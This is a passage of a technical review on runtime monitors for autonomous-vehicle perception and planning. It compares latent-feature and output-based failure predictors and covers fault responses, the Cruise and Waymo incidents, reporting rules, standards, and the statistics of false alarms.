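Adding internal features gave no statistically resolved gain, since the 95% interval for the change always included zero. For LaneSegNet, the interval ran from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.008. When the researchers repeated the training with five random starting points, the average gain was 0.006 and its interval extended to 0.027, so a small benefit is still possible.

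A weaker baseline would have led to the opposite conclusion, that internal access was necessary. In a version of the VAD test that also counted collisions as failures, the internal features scored 0.844. That was higher than vehicle state and command (0.753) or trajectory and command (0.815), but vehicle state, trajectory and command together scored 0.900.

VAD computes its trajectory from its planning features, so those features must already contain, in some form, anything the trajectory reveals. A likely explanation for the result is that a small predictor can learn more easily from 24 meaningful numbers than from 512 obscure ones. A larger predictor, or more examples of failure, might extract additional information from the features.

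### How much depends on the definition of failure

LaneSegNet's average error was 0.50 metres, the same as the limit for a failure, so many of the failures were close to its ordinary performance. At their chosen thresholds, the lane monitors trained on internal features, outputs or both flagged 28% to 36% of frames. The output-based monitor flagged 33%, with an average error of 0.65 metres, compared with 0.43 metres for the rest. That difference might justify trusting the lane map less in flagged frames, but drivers would not accept takeover requests that often.

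Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.75 metres reduces the share of frames counted as failures from 80.4% to 13.8%. The internal monitor's AUROC stayed between 0.703 and 0.781 across this range without retraining. The lane test excludes frames with no matched lane and does not count missing or falsely detected lanes as errors.

VAD's disagreement with the human driver is an imperfect sign of danger. Three seconds into the plan, 79.2% of plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the driver's position, while 31.5% were more than a metre to one side. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed or timing, and driving a little slower than the human is not necessarily a mistake.

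The evaluation may also be circular, because the researchers calculated the error from the same planned trajectory that the output-based monitor reads. The monitor might score well only because some plans, such as long ones at high speed, leave more room for disagreement.

As a control, the researchers used the last two failures in the table, boundary contact and passing too close to a road user. These depend on the real positions of the road's edge and of other road users, which no monitor received. The output-based monitor still predicted boundary contact better, and adding internal features still did not help. The two monitors performed equally on close passes, and neither performed well. The control removes only part of the circularity, because both labels still depend on the planned trajectory.

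The audit is also limited to two models and mostly small predictors. It uses recorded data, so nobody can tell whether a flagged plan would have led to a crash. It appropriately claims only that a high AUROC from internal features does not show that a monitor needs those features.

### RiskMonitor reads the planner's view of other road users

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for internal signals. Their RiskMonitor predicts whether a planned trajectory will come within 1 metre of another road user during the next three seconds. They call this a collision, although many such plans would only be near misses. This label applied to 7.4% to 8.1% of the frames tested, depending on the planner.

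The basic version, RiskMonitor-T, takes as input the planner's tokens, which are the vectors that represent its own plan and each road user just before it turns them into trajectories. An attention mechanism weighs each road user in relation to the plan. RiskMonitor-G also receives the planner's predicted position of each road user relative to the car at six future moments. It scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to the overall risk, because a collision with any one of them is enough for the plan to fail.

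Failures were rare, so the researchers trained four copies of each monitor, each on all the failures and a different quarter of the other frames. The final score is the average of the four copies' scores.

They compared both versions with a simple rule that checks whether the planner predicts that another road user will be in the way of its plan. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch progressively more failures.

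| Planner | Simple rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 / 37% | 0.824 / 36% | 0.903 / 62% |
| VAD | 0.716 / 38% | 0.851 / 40% | 0.907 / 51% |
| GenAD | 0.769 / 44% | 0.873 / 46% | 0.903 / 56% |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 / 48% | 0.876 / 46% | 0.908 / 55% |

The simple rule is a strong output-only baseline. The token-only monitor had a significantly better AUROC than the rule on three of the four planners, but its average precision was not significantly better on any of them. RiskMonitor-G had a significantly better AUROC than the rule on all four planners and better average precision on all but SparseDrive.

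Most of RiskMonitor-G's advantage over the token-only version came from the predicted positions, which are outputs. On UniAD, adding them raised average precision by 17 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that tokens and positions complement each other. But they did not train a monitor on the positions and the plan without the tokens, which is the comparison the audit calls for. Their results show that the combination works well but do not establish whether the tokens are necessary.

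RiskMonitor also exposes a weakness in the audit. On VAD, the token-only version reached 0.851, while the audit's monitors scored only about 0.70 on passing within a metre of a road user. The two teams defined this failure differently, and it was more common in the audit (12.8% of frames, compared with 7.7%), so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the audit's monitors did not use much of the available evidence. Its output-based monitor did not receive VAD's predictions for other road users.

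The strongest evidence for using tokens comes from objects that the planner failed to detect, which were involved in 11% to 21% of the collisions. An undetected object has no predicted position, yet the token-only monitor tended to score these frames as riskier than safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89. The network apparently retains some information about the object, but often too little for a useful alarm. At a 10% false alarm rate, this monitor caught 13% to 52% of collisions with undetected objects, compared with 57% to 66% of the others.

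The researchers also counted whole events, because one dangerous situation can span several frames. RiskMonitor-G warned of 34% to 54% of the collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The test drives lasted only 50 minutes in total, too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

Finally, they connected the monitors to the brakes in a simulator. UniAD alone crashed in 63.9% of runs. Braking in response to an alarm reduced this to 33.3% with the simple rule, 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T and 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G. When another vehicle approached head-on, the token-only version did best, with a crash rate of 43.6%, compared with 55.6% for RiskMonitor-G and 81.6% for the rule. Every scenario was dangerous by design, so the test does not measure how often the monitors would brake unnecessarily on ordinary roads.

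### EvoEye reads messages between modules

*EvoEye* predicts collisions in Baidu's Apollo from the messages that its modules exchange. The monitor reads the last five frames (a quarter of a second) of detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the planned trajectory and the control commands. Small networks encode each kind of message, and another network combines the encodings into a risk score. The monitor has about 25,000 parameters and takes 2.5 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor.

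The researchers trained the monitor on simulated drives in two settings, a highway where other cars cut in and an intersection where the car has no protected right of way. They labeled a frame unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of about 5%, the monitor detected 49% of unsafe frames on the highway and 65% at the intersection. The best competing method in each setting detected 11% and 35%, respectively.

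Those baselines were two fixed rules, time to collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and an autoencoder trained only on collision-free frames. None had learned from examples of collisions, so part of EvoEye's lead probably comes from training on labelled failures. A more informative comparison gave the same network only obstacle messages. Its AUROC was 0.719 on the highway and 0.905 at the intersection, and adding the other modules' messages raised these to 0.774 and 0.918. This supports reading messages from several modules, but it doesn't show whether reading activations would help, because all these messages are module outputs.

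The monitor also raised an alarm in all 25 highway test runs that ended in a collision. However, only 37.3% of the runs with an alarm ended in a collision, so it must also have raised alarms in about 42 of the 50 safe runs. The reported median warning time on the highway, 4.2 seconds, is longer than the three-second window, so at least half of the first alarms came on frames that the researchers had labelled as safe.

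### Failures missing from the training examples

A trained predictor learns whatever separates the marked failures from the other frames, which may have little to do with their cause. In the audit's test of VAD's final heading, for example, large errors were common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor given only the driving command reached an AUROC of 0.795. On sharply curved paths, where most of these failures happened, every monitor was close to chance. A predictor that has learned to associate failure with turns would rate a new kind of failure on a straight road as low risk.

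A monitor that uses a planner's activations may learn features of a street instead of signs of a collision. Xiong and colleagues found that UniAD's planning tokens formed clusters specific to particular recordings, and tokens from new recordings often fell elsewhere. Both teams also trained their planner monitors on the same drives used to train the planners. A planner usually makes smaller errors on those drives than on new roads, so the monitors may have had too few examples of the mistakes they are meant to predict.

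EvoEye tries to find what its monitor misses by searching for scenarios in which the monitor's score is wrong. For a simulated run x with n time steps, it calculates the average difference between the score p and the label y:

f(x) = (1 / n) · Σ |p − y|

A frame just before a collision adds 0.9 to the sum if the monitor gives it a score of 0.1. A safe frame with a score of 0.9 adds the same amount, so the search looks for false alarms as well as missed collisions.

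The software picks an earlier run at random and checks the monitor's errors on runs in which the other cars had nearly the same speeds and timing. If those errors are large or vary a lot, the software will probably try a similar scenario next. Otherwise, it is more likely to pick one from anywhere in the range. After every 20 new runs, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

Six hours of this search raised the share of unsafe frames caught from 49% to 56% on the highway and from 65% to 75% at the intersection. The updated monitor caught 31% of the unsafe frames that the original had missed on the highway and 48% of those it had missed at the intersection. A monitor retrained on six hours of randomly chosen scenarios caught 14% and 39%. The targeted search was therefore better than random sampling, though most of the improvement at the intersection came simply from having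 more data.

The search can vary only the parameters its designers included, 20 in the highway scenario and 10 in the intersection scenario, such as the positions, speeds and start times of other cars. It might find that the monitor misses a late cut-in at a particular speed, but it could not reveal a problem with flooded roads, because neither scenario contains water and the software labels only collisions as failures.

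## What the vehicle does after an alarm

An alarm affects how the vehicle drives only when other software responds by slowing the vehicle, stopping it or calling for help. That software receives many false alarms, and its response can injure someone even when the alarm is correct.

### From alarm to response

When a lidar check finds points in the lane ahead that match no listed object, a filter often accepts the alarm only after several in a row. At the 5% false alarm rate in the first section's example, three false alarms in a row would occur only about every 14 minutes if they were independent. A confusing shadow usually lasts for several frames, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting for three alarms also delays every true alarm by at least 0.2 seconds.

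Filters usually clear an alarm more slowly than they raise it, which stops the car from switching back and forth between two behaviours. Some faults "latch", meaning they stay active until the vehicle restarts or a technician clears them.

The software then updates the health state of each function, such as detecting pedestrians ahead or seeing into the lane on the left. Mud on a left-hand camera might block the view of the left lane without affecting pedestrian detection ahead, so the car could continue in its lane but not move left.

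A fault manager selects a response based on these health states and the speed, road and traffic. If alarms call for different responses, it normally picks the most restrictive one. It also has to check that the response doesn't depend on the function that failed, because a car that can't see the cycle lane on its right shouldn't pull over across it.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability the vehicle retained. The ranking appears in a technical report that the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote and Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

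| Degraded state | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless malfunction that needs service | Finish the shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, with stricter limits if needed, and return for repair |
| DS3 | Malfunction that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at a safe place beside the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Use the secondary system to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
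| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

These states depend on malfunctions. A detector that misses a pedestrian while running normally would not trigger any of them.

A backup is useful only if the diagnostics switch to it at the right time. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, give this formula for the reliability of two identical modules with diagnostics and a perfect switch:

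R_s = R² + 2cR(1 − R)

R is the probability that one module works throughout a period, and c is the probability that the diagnostics identify a faulty module and disconnect it. If R is 0.99 and c is 1, the pair fails once in 10,000 periods. It fails about 21 times if c is 0.9 and 100 times if c is 0.5, which is as often as a single module fails. The formula also assumes that the modules fail independently, but two detectors in the same fog do not.

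### From a discounted sensor to a stop in the lane

The mildest response is to give one sensor less weight. Suppose a camera puts a car 30 metres ahead, radar puts it at 34 metres, and both measurements have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate of 32 metres. If the software responds to an alarm by raising the camera's standard deviation to 3 metres, the estimate moves to 33.6 metres. If the camera was right, the car is 3.6 metres closer than the distance the planner uses.

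Slowing down helps against many kinds of error. With a half-second delay before braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 metres from 30 km/h. Driving slower also gives the detector more time to find a pedestrian it has missed. If it never finds her, the car still hits her, but at a lower speed.

A car can also restrict its operational design domain, for example by avoiding motorways after losing a long-range radar. A company can do the same for its whole fleet, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that every affected car had the interim update by 20 April, the day of the incident, and that service in San Antonio remained suspended. Such restrictions can take effect before engineers repair the software, but they work only for hazards that someone can locate or forecast.

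If the road is merely confusing, a driverless car can request help from remote staff. They typically answer a question or suggest a path, while the car still controls its own steering and brakes. The car usually has to wait somewhere for the answer.

A car with a driver can request a takeover. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in that time, so it must still be able to drive safely after the alarm. A Level 2 system relies on the driver to watch the road throughout, but a late alert, as in the Tesla crashes, is much less useful.

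Forrai and colleagues list three emergency manoeuvres: stopping in the same lane, moving to the emergency lane and stopping, and driving slowly along the emergency lane to the nearest garage. Stopping in the same lane demands the least of a damaged system, since the car only has to brake and hold its course. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but requires it to see and cross other lanes.

A hard stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a robotaxi at 50 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² because of a false alarm, and a driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if the driver then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at about 33 km/h. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver can stop in time by braking at 6 m/s².

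Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term describes a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. For example, a car stopped on a level crossing could satisfy the definition.

### The time budget

ISO 26262 defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which is roughly the time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detecting the fault and completing the reaction must fit within it:

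t_detection + t_reaction ≤ t_tolerance

The same calculation applies to a wrong output, although there may be no fault from which to measure the time. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 40 metres ahead whom the detector has just missed. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 16 metres, so the car must start braking within 1.7 seconds.

Forrai and colleagues measured a delay of 0.3 seconds before a vehicle at low speed began to respond to a command. Acceleration or braking then rose gradually, which added roughly another 0.2 seconds. That leaves 1.2 seconds for everything before the brake command. A monitor uses 0.4 seconds of this if it needs three frames to confirm the alarm, plus 0.1 seconds each for its own computation and for the fault manager. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond is too late, as is a remote operator. Sudden problems therefore need an automatic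 response, and people can help only when the car has time to wait.

A switch to a backup controller has a similar deadline. Forrai and colleagues define a safe set of states from which the backup could still avoid a collision:

C_S = { x : φ(x, t) ∈ C_A for all t ≥ 0 }

Here x is the present state of the vehicles, φ(x, t) is their predicted state after the backup has been driving for t seconds, and C_A contains every state with enough distance between the vehicles. Two cars 15 metres apart may be in C_A but outside C_S if the rear car is going too fast to stop. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the vehicle leaves C_S. In this design, diagnostics also check the backup, and if it fails, they signal the main controller to perform the emergency manoeuvre while it still can.

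### Two monitors on a Volkswagen

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), who also compared a camera and a lidar on a model car, designed a full chain from monitor to response in *Connected Dependability Cage*. It uses two monitors to reconfigure a car's perception system.

The Function Monitor compares the object lists from several learned detectors within a safe zone, as the model car does, using tolerances from the hazard analysis. If one detector disagrees with the majority, a voter excludes its output before the software merges the lists. The car keeps driving with the remaining detectors.

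The second, the Anomaly Monitor, checks camera images for scenes unlike the training data, using autoencoders and related networks. An alarm means that all the learned detectors may be unreliable, so the design switches to a fallback with no learned components. The fallback groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. With this reduced view of the road, the car can continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

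Either alarm also starts a data recording. If the car can't resolve a problem itself, it alerts a remote control centre, where an operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to the scene.

The researchers tested the monitors separately in a car park, using a Volkswagen ID.3 with a camera and a lidar. In the first test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera detector labelled the picture as a truck, while the lidar detector did not classify the box as a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the Function Monitor reported the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

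In the second test, a person lay on the ground ahead of the car. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car again made an emergency stop. The team then retrained the perception model on the recorded data and repeated the test. The model now recognised the person as a pedestrian, so the monitor raised no alarm and triggered no emergency stop.

Both alarms triggered the strongest response in the design, and the milder responses remain untested. With only two detectors, the voter had no majority to follow, and the team did not validate the switch to the fallback. The fallback might also have had trouble detecting the person on the ground, because its size limits for pedestrians could exclude someone lying down.

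Once the Anomaly Monitor stops reacting to people lying on the road, the ordinary planner has to brake for them. The paper does not report whether it did so in the repeat test. One retrained scene is weak evidence that the detector would recognise other people in other positions. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative, so it gives no false alarm rate or share of failures caught. They plan quantitative tests on public roads.

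### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's data, and Koopman added the times when remote staff became involved.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
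|---|---|
| −0.78 s | Pedestrian lands in the car's lane; last chance to avoid contact by braking |
| −0.25 s | Car commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | Car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | Car stops |
| 1.83 s | Car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Traction control activates because her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
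| 5.8 s | Difference in wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | Car stops for good |

The collision detection system chose the response partly from the location of the impact, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidars used for tracking could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, although she was in front of it.

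Exponent found that this error was the root cause of the second movement. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its stored map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on.

The pedestrian's changing classification did not affect the choice of response, because the system treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. It correctly assumed that the car might have hit a person but got her location wrong.

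A diagnostic that compared the wheels' rotation eventually stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and when the accumulated difference grew large enough, the car entered a degraded state and ended the manoeuvre. The software had still not recognised that someone was underneath. Exponent calls this response an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that the degraded state slows the car gradually, which fits the three seconds the car took to stop. Without this response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

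The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the left-hand camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs without classifying or tracking them. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move again without approval from remote staff. In this case, the remote staff connected too late to prevent the movement because the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second.

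Waiting is also risky, because a stopped car in a live lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But after this kind of impact, waiting a few seconds would have done little harm compared with driving over someone.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 driving systems. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that the car would have remained stationary with the new version.

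Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. Cruise commissioned the investigation and supplied its data, and the published version withholds many technical details, including how the collision detector estimates severity. The account of the vehicle's second movement is still unfavourable to Cruise, because it concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

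### A blackout and a queue for remote help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in traffic for an answer.

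A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. Suppose 30 people each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 60 a minute. If 80 requests arrive each minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last in line will wait more than three minutes. Waiting cars also add to the congestion, which may lead to more requests.

Waymo had adopted the cautious confirmation rule during its early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. The response failed because one event affected hundreds of cars at once and they all depended on the same staff. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

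*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and figures Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The city infers that as many as 64 stoppages required retrieval. The 1,593 stoppages may include cars held up by ordinary gridlock, so the total does not show how many cars were waiting for confirmation.

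One of the stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., because ending new trips does not move cars that have already stopped.

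Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, points out that clearing them could require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests for human confirmation, but it also means that no human checks some of the crossings that the software had flagged as doubtful. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that city officials and Waymo agreed at a later hearing that the company relied too heavily on first responders to move disabled vehicles.

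### Records and reports

A car can't keep or transmit everything it senses. Aslam and colleagues' test vehicle produces about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. Vehicles therefore tend to hold recent data in temporary memory and save it permanently only after a trigger such as an alarm, a takeover, hard braking or a collision. The saved log should include the inputs, the object list, the planned trajectory, the health states and the software version, with synchronised timestamps. Otherwise, engineers may not be able to work out why the car acted as it did.

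The length of the recording can matter as much as the trigger. Within seconds of its crash, the Cruise car sent the remote centre a three-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Remote staff knew about the dragging only because they also had a live connection. According to Koopman, the company's crisis team had to find out about the dragging for itself early the next morning.

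Companies can also fail to pass on what they know. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

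In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. Under the terms at the time, Cruise filed reports one, ten and thirty days after the crash. NHTSA amended the order in 2025 and now allows five days for the most urgent reports.

Crash reporting misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. When NHTSA opened its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports filed under its crash-reporting order. It also found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. California collects data on stoppages, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the details, so San Francisco can't see how long Waymo's cars blocked particular streets.

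If no monitor detects a wrong output, and the car neither brakes hard nor hits anything, there may be no trigger to save the data. The log might show a smooth drive with every function marked healthy. For example, a detector could miss a pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement in time, and the developer would never receive the recording.

Test drivers can fill part of this gap. In the company reports that Forrai and colleagues analysed, test drivers initiated 89% of disengagements and the automated system 11%, which suggests that people often intervene when the system has not asked them to. These percentages may largely reflect Apple's practices, because Apple reported 5,982 disengagements, compared with 170 for Waymo and nine for Cruise. A driverless car has no test driver, so its developer must rely on random samples, later analysis and public complaints to find failures that its monitors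 missed.

### What standards and regulations require

Five documents set out most of the duties that apply to this chain.

| Document | Status | Detection and response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Detect specified faults and reach a safe state in time | Safety case, including tests of the safety mechanisms |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Reduce risk from performance limits and foreseeable misuse, by restricting the function if necessary | Validation results and monitoring in the field |
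| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Set safety requirements for AI elements and the measures around them | Assurance argument, kept up to date after release |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Address faults, degraded operation and the limits of autonomy | Safety case, independent assessment and safety indicators |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Detect failures, request a takeover and perform a minimum risk manoeuvre | Type approval, audit and an onboard event record |

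ISO 26262 is the most specific about timing. Its requirements follow from the hazard analysis for each system. At Levels 4 and 5, that analysis often leads to a requirement to keep operating after a failure, because no one can take over if a driverless car switches off its steering. The standard itself does not mandate continued operation, contrary to what Aslam and colleagues say.

The wrong side-impact judgement in the Cruise crash fits ISO 21448 more closely, since Exponent found no underlying fault. This standard requires the manufacturer to look for limitations that could cause such errors before release and to keep monitoring vehicles in use, but it sets no maximum rate of missed detections. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers training data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard requires.

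UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a structured safety case in which the developer argues that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists topics the argument must address and calls for the developer to track indicators that would show an assumption to be false. For instance, if a safety case assumed that remote staff answer within ten seconds, a rising response time would be a warning before vehicles waiting for help began to block streets.

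The ISO and UL documents are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. UN Regulation No. 157 is binding for approvals in countries that apply it, but the United States does not apply it. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and turn on its hazard lights. An onboard recorder must store events such as activation, takeover requests, minimum risk manoeuvres and severe failures. These records can establish whether the car issued a takeover request, but they would have no entry for a detector error that triggers none of the events the recorder must store.

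The regulation covers only automated lane keeping with a driver available, so it doesn't apply to robotaxis. The UN's vehicle regulation forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including driverless ones. The proposal combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

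## Why rare failures are hard to identify in real time

Because dangerous errors are rare, almost all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches nearly every dangerous error. For example, a hypothetical detector processes ten frames a second and makes a dangerous error in one frame out of 100,000. Its monitor catches 95% of those errors and flags 1% of correct outputs. In an hour of driving, or 36,000 frames, the monitor raises about 360 false alarms and 0.34 true ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct.

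If the detector were worse and failed in one frame out of 50, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, about two-thirds. Test sets often have failure rates at least that high, so results on them are a poor guide to how the monitor will perform on the road.

### How low the false alarm rate has to be

The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and changes only the false alarm rate.

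| False alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 360 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 49% |
| About 3 in 100 million | 0.001 | 99.7% |

The last row shows what a driverless car would need if one needless stop in 1,000 hours were acceptable. Published monitors fall far short of this. The lane monitors in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* flagged about a third of all frames in a test where failures were common.

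The AUROC barely reflects this gap. Suppose the monitor's scores for failures and successes follow normal distributions with the same spread. Catching 95% of failures at a false alarm rate of 1% then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9975, and the last row of the table corresponds to 0.9999997. A difference of 0.0025 in AUROC therefore corresponds to a 360,000-fold difference in the number of false alarms.

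Such a low rate is also slow to verify. If a test produces no false alarms at all, the amount of testing needed to show that their rate is below p is

N = −ln(α) / p

where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. For a risk of 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so engineers would need 3,000 hours of driving without a single false alarm to support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000 hours. After a significant change to the detector or the monitor, they would have to justify relying on the old result.

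### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A filter that requires five consecutive alarms at ten frames a second delays the vehicle's response by 0.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 8 metres. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 280,000 hours, and the filter would solve the false-alarm problem.

A perception error in one measurement cycle makes an error in the next more likely. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that the causes, such as a gust of heavy rain, a low sun or an object that reflects little light, often last for a few seconds. A calculation that treats these errors as independent can severely underestimate how often they repeat. A monitor's false alarms can persist for the same reasons.

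Suppose a false alarm in one frame has a 90% chance of continuing into the next. The 360 false alarms per hour then come in about 36 episodes averaging ten frames each, and 24 of those episodes last at least five frames. The filter therefore leaves 24 false alarms an hour instead of one in 280,000 hours.

The filter also removes some true alarms. If an error lasts exactly five frames and the monitor has an independent 95% chance of catching it in each, it raises all five alarms only 77% of the time. This loss is less serious than it seems. Berk and colleagues note that an error in a single cycle rarely causes unsafe behaviour, because functions such as collision protection react only to consistent information. The errors that matter most tend to persist, but persistent false alarms also pass the filter.

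Weather can change the overall error rate for minutes or hours, so a threshold that works on a dry day may produce a stream of alarms in a storm. Raising the threshold automatically when alarms become frequent would reduce them, but the detector is also most likely to be wrong in a storm. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, warn that thresholds on the alarm rate can suppress isolated true alarms, and that automatic threshold adjustment is brittle.

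One proposal is to measure how risky a state is and how long or how often the robot stays in it, instead of only counting alarms. A severe anomaly could then trigger an emergency stop quickly, while a mild one would have to persist before triggering a stop. Assigning the risk is difficult. If a machine has only a few operating conditions, engineers can map the risk by testing, but for an autonomous vehicle they would have to train a model to estimate it, and that model could also be wrong.

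### When the component and its monitor fail together

Suppose a component fails in one frame out of 10,000, and its monitor is unable to recognise an error in one frame out of 100. If the two conditions were independent, the monitor would miss 1% of the failures. If they have a correlation ρ, the probability that both occur in the same frame is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

If a component fails with probability 0.0001, its monitor fails with probability 0.01, and the correlation between the two failures is 0.05, then both fail together with probability of about 0.00005. The monitor therefore misses about half of the component's failures.

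A correlation of 0.05 between the monitor's blind frames and the component's failures is large for events this rare. Blind frames are 100 times as common as failures, so even if every failure fell in a blind frame, the correlation would be only about 0.1. Keeping the share of missed failures at 2% would require a correlation of about 0.001.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often pairs of neural networks misclassified the same images, which were handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks trained on the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on the photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Using different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference.

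On the letters, each separately trained network was wrong about 10% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.58, so when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62% of the time.

The networks' errors were most correlated on the images they classified most confidently. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by the combined entropy of the two softmax outputs. In the most confident eighth of the images, the correlation was close to 1, while in the least confident eighth it was about 0.25 for separately trained networks. Confident errors are rare, so a few mislabelled or misleading images could account for much of this pattern. It is still a concern for monitors that depend on disagreement. Such a monitor can detect an error when two networks choose different wrong letters, but not when two detectors miss the same pedestrian, because their outputs then agree.

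A mild penalty for shared errors during training lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A much stronger penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

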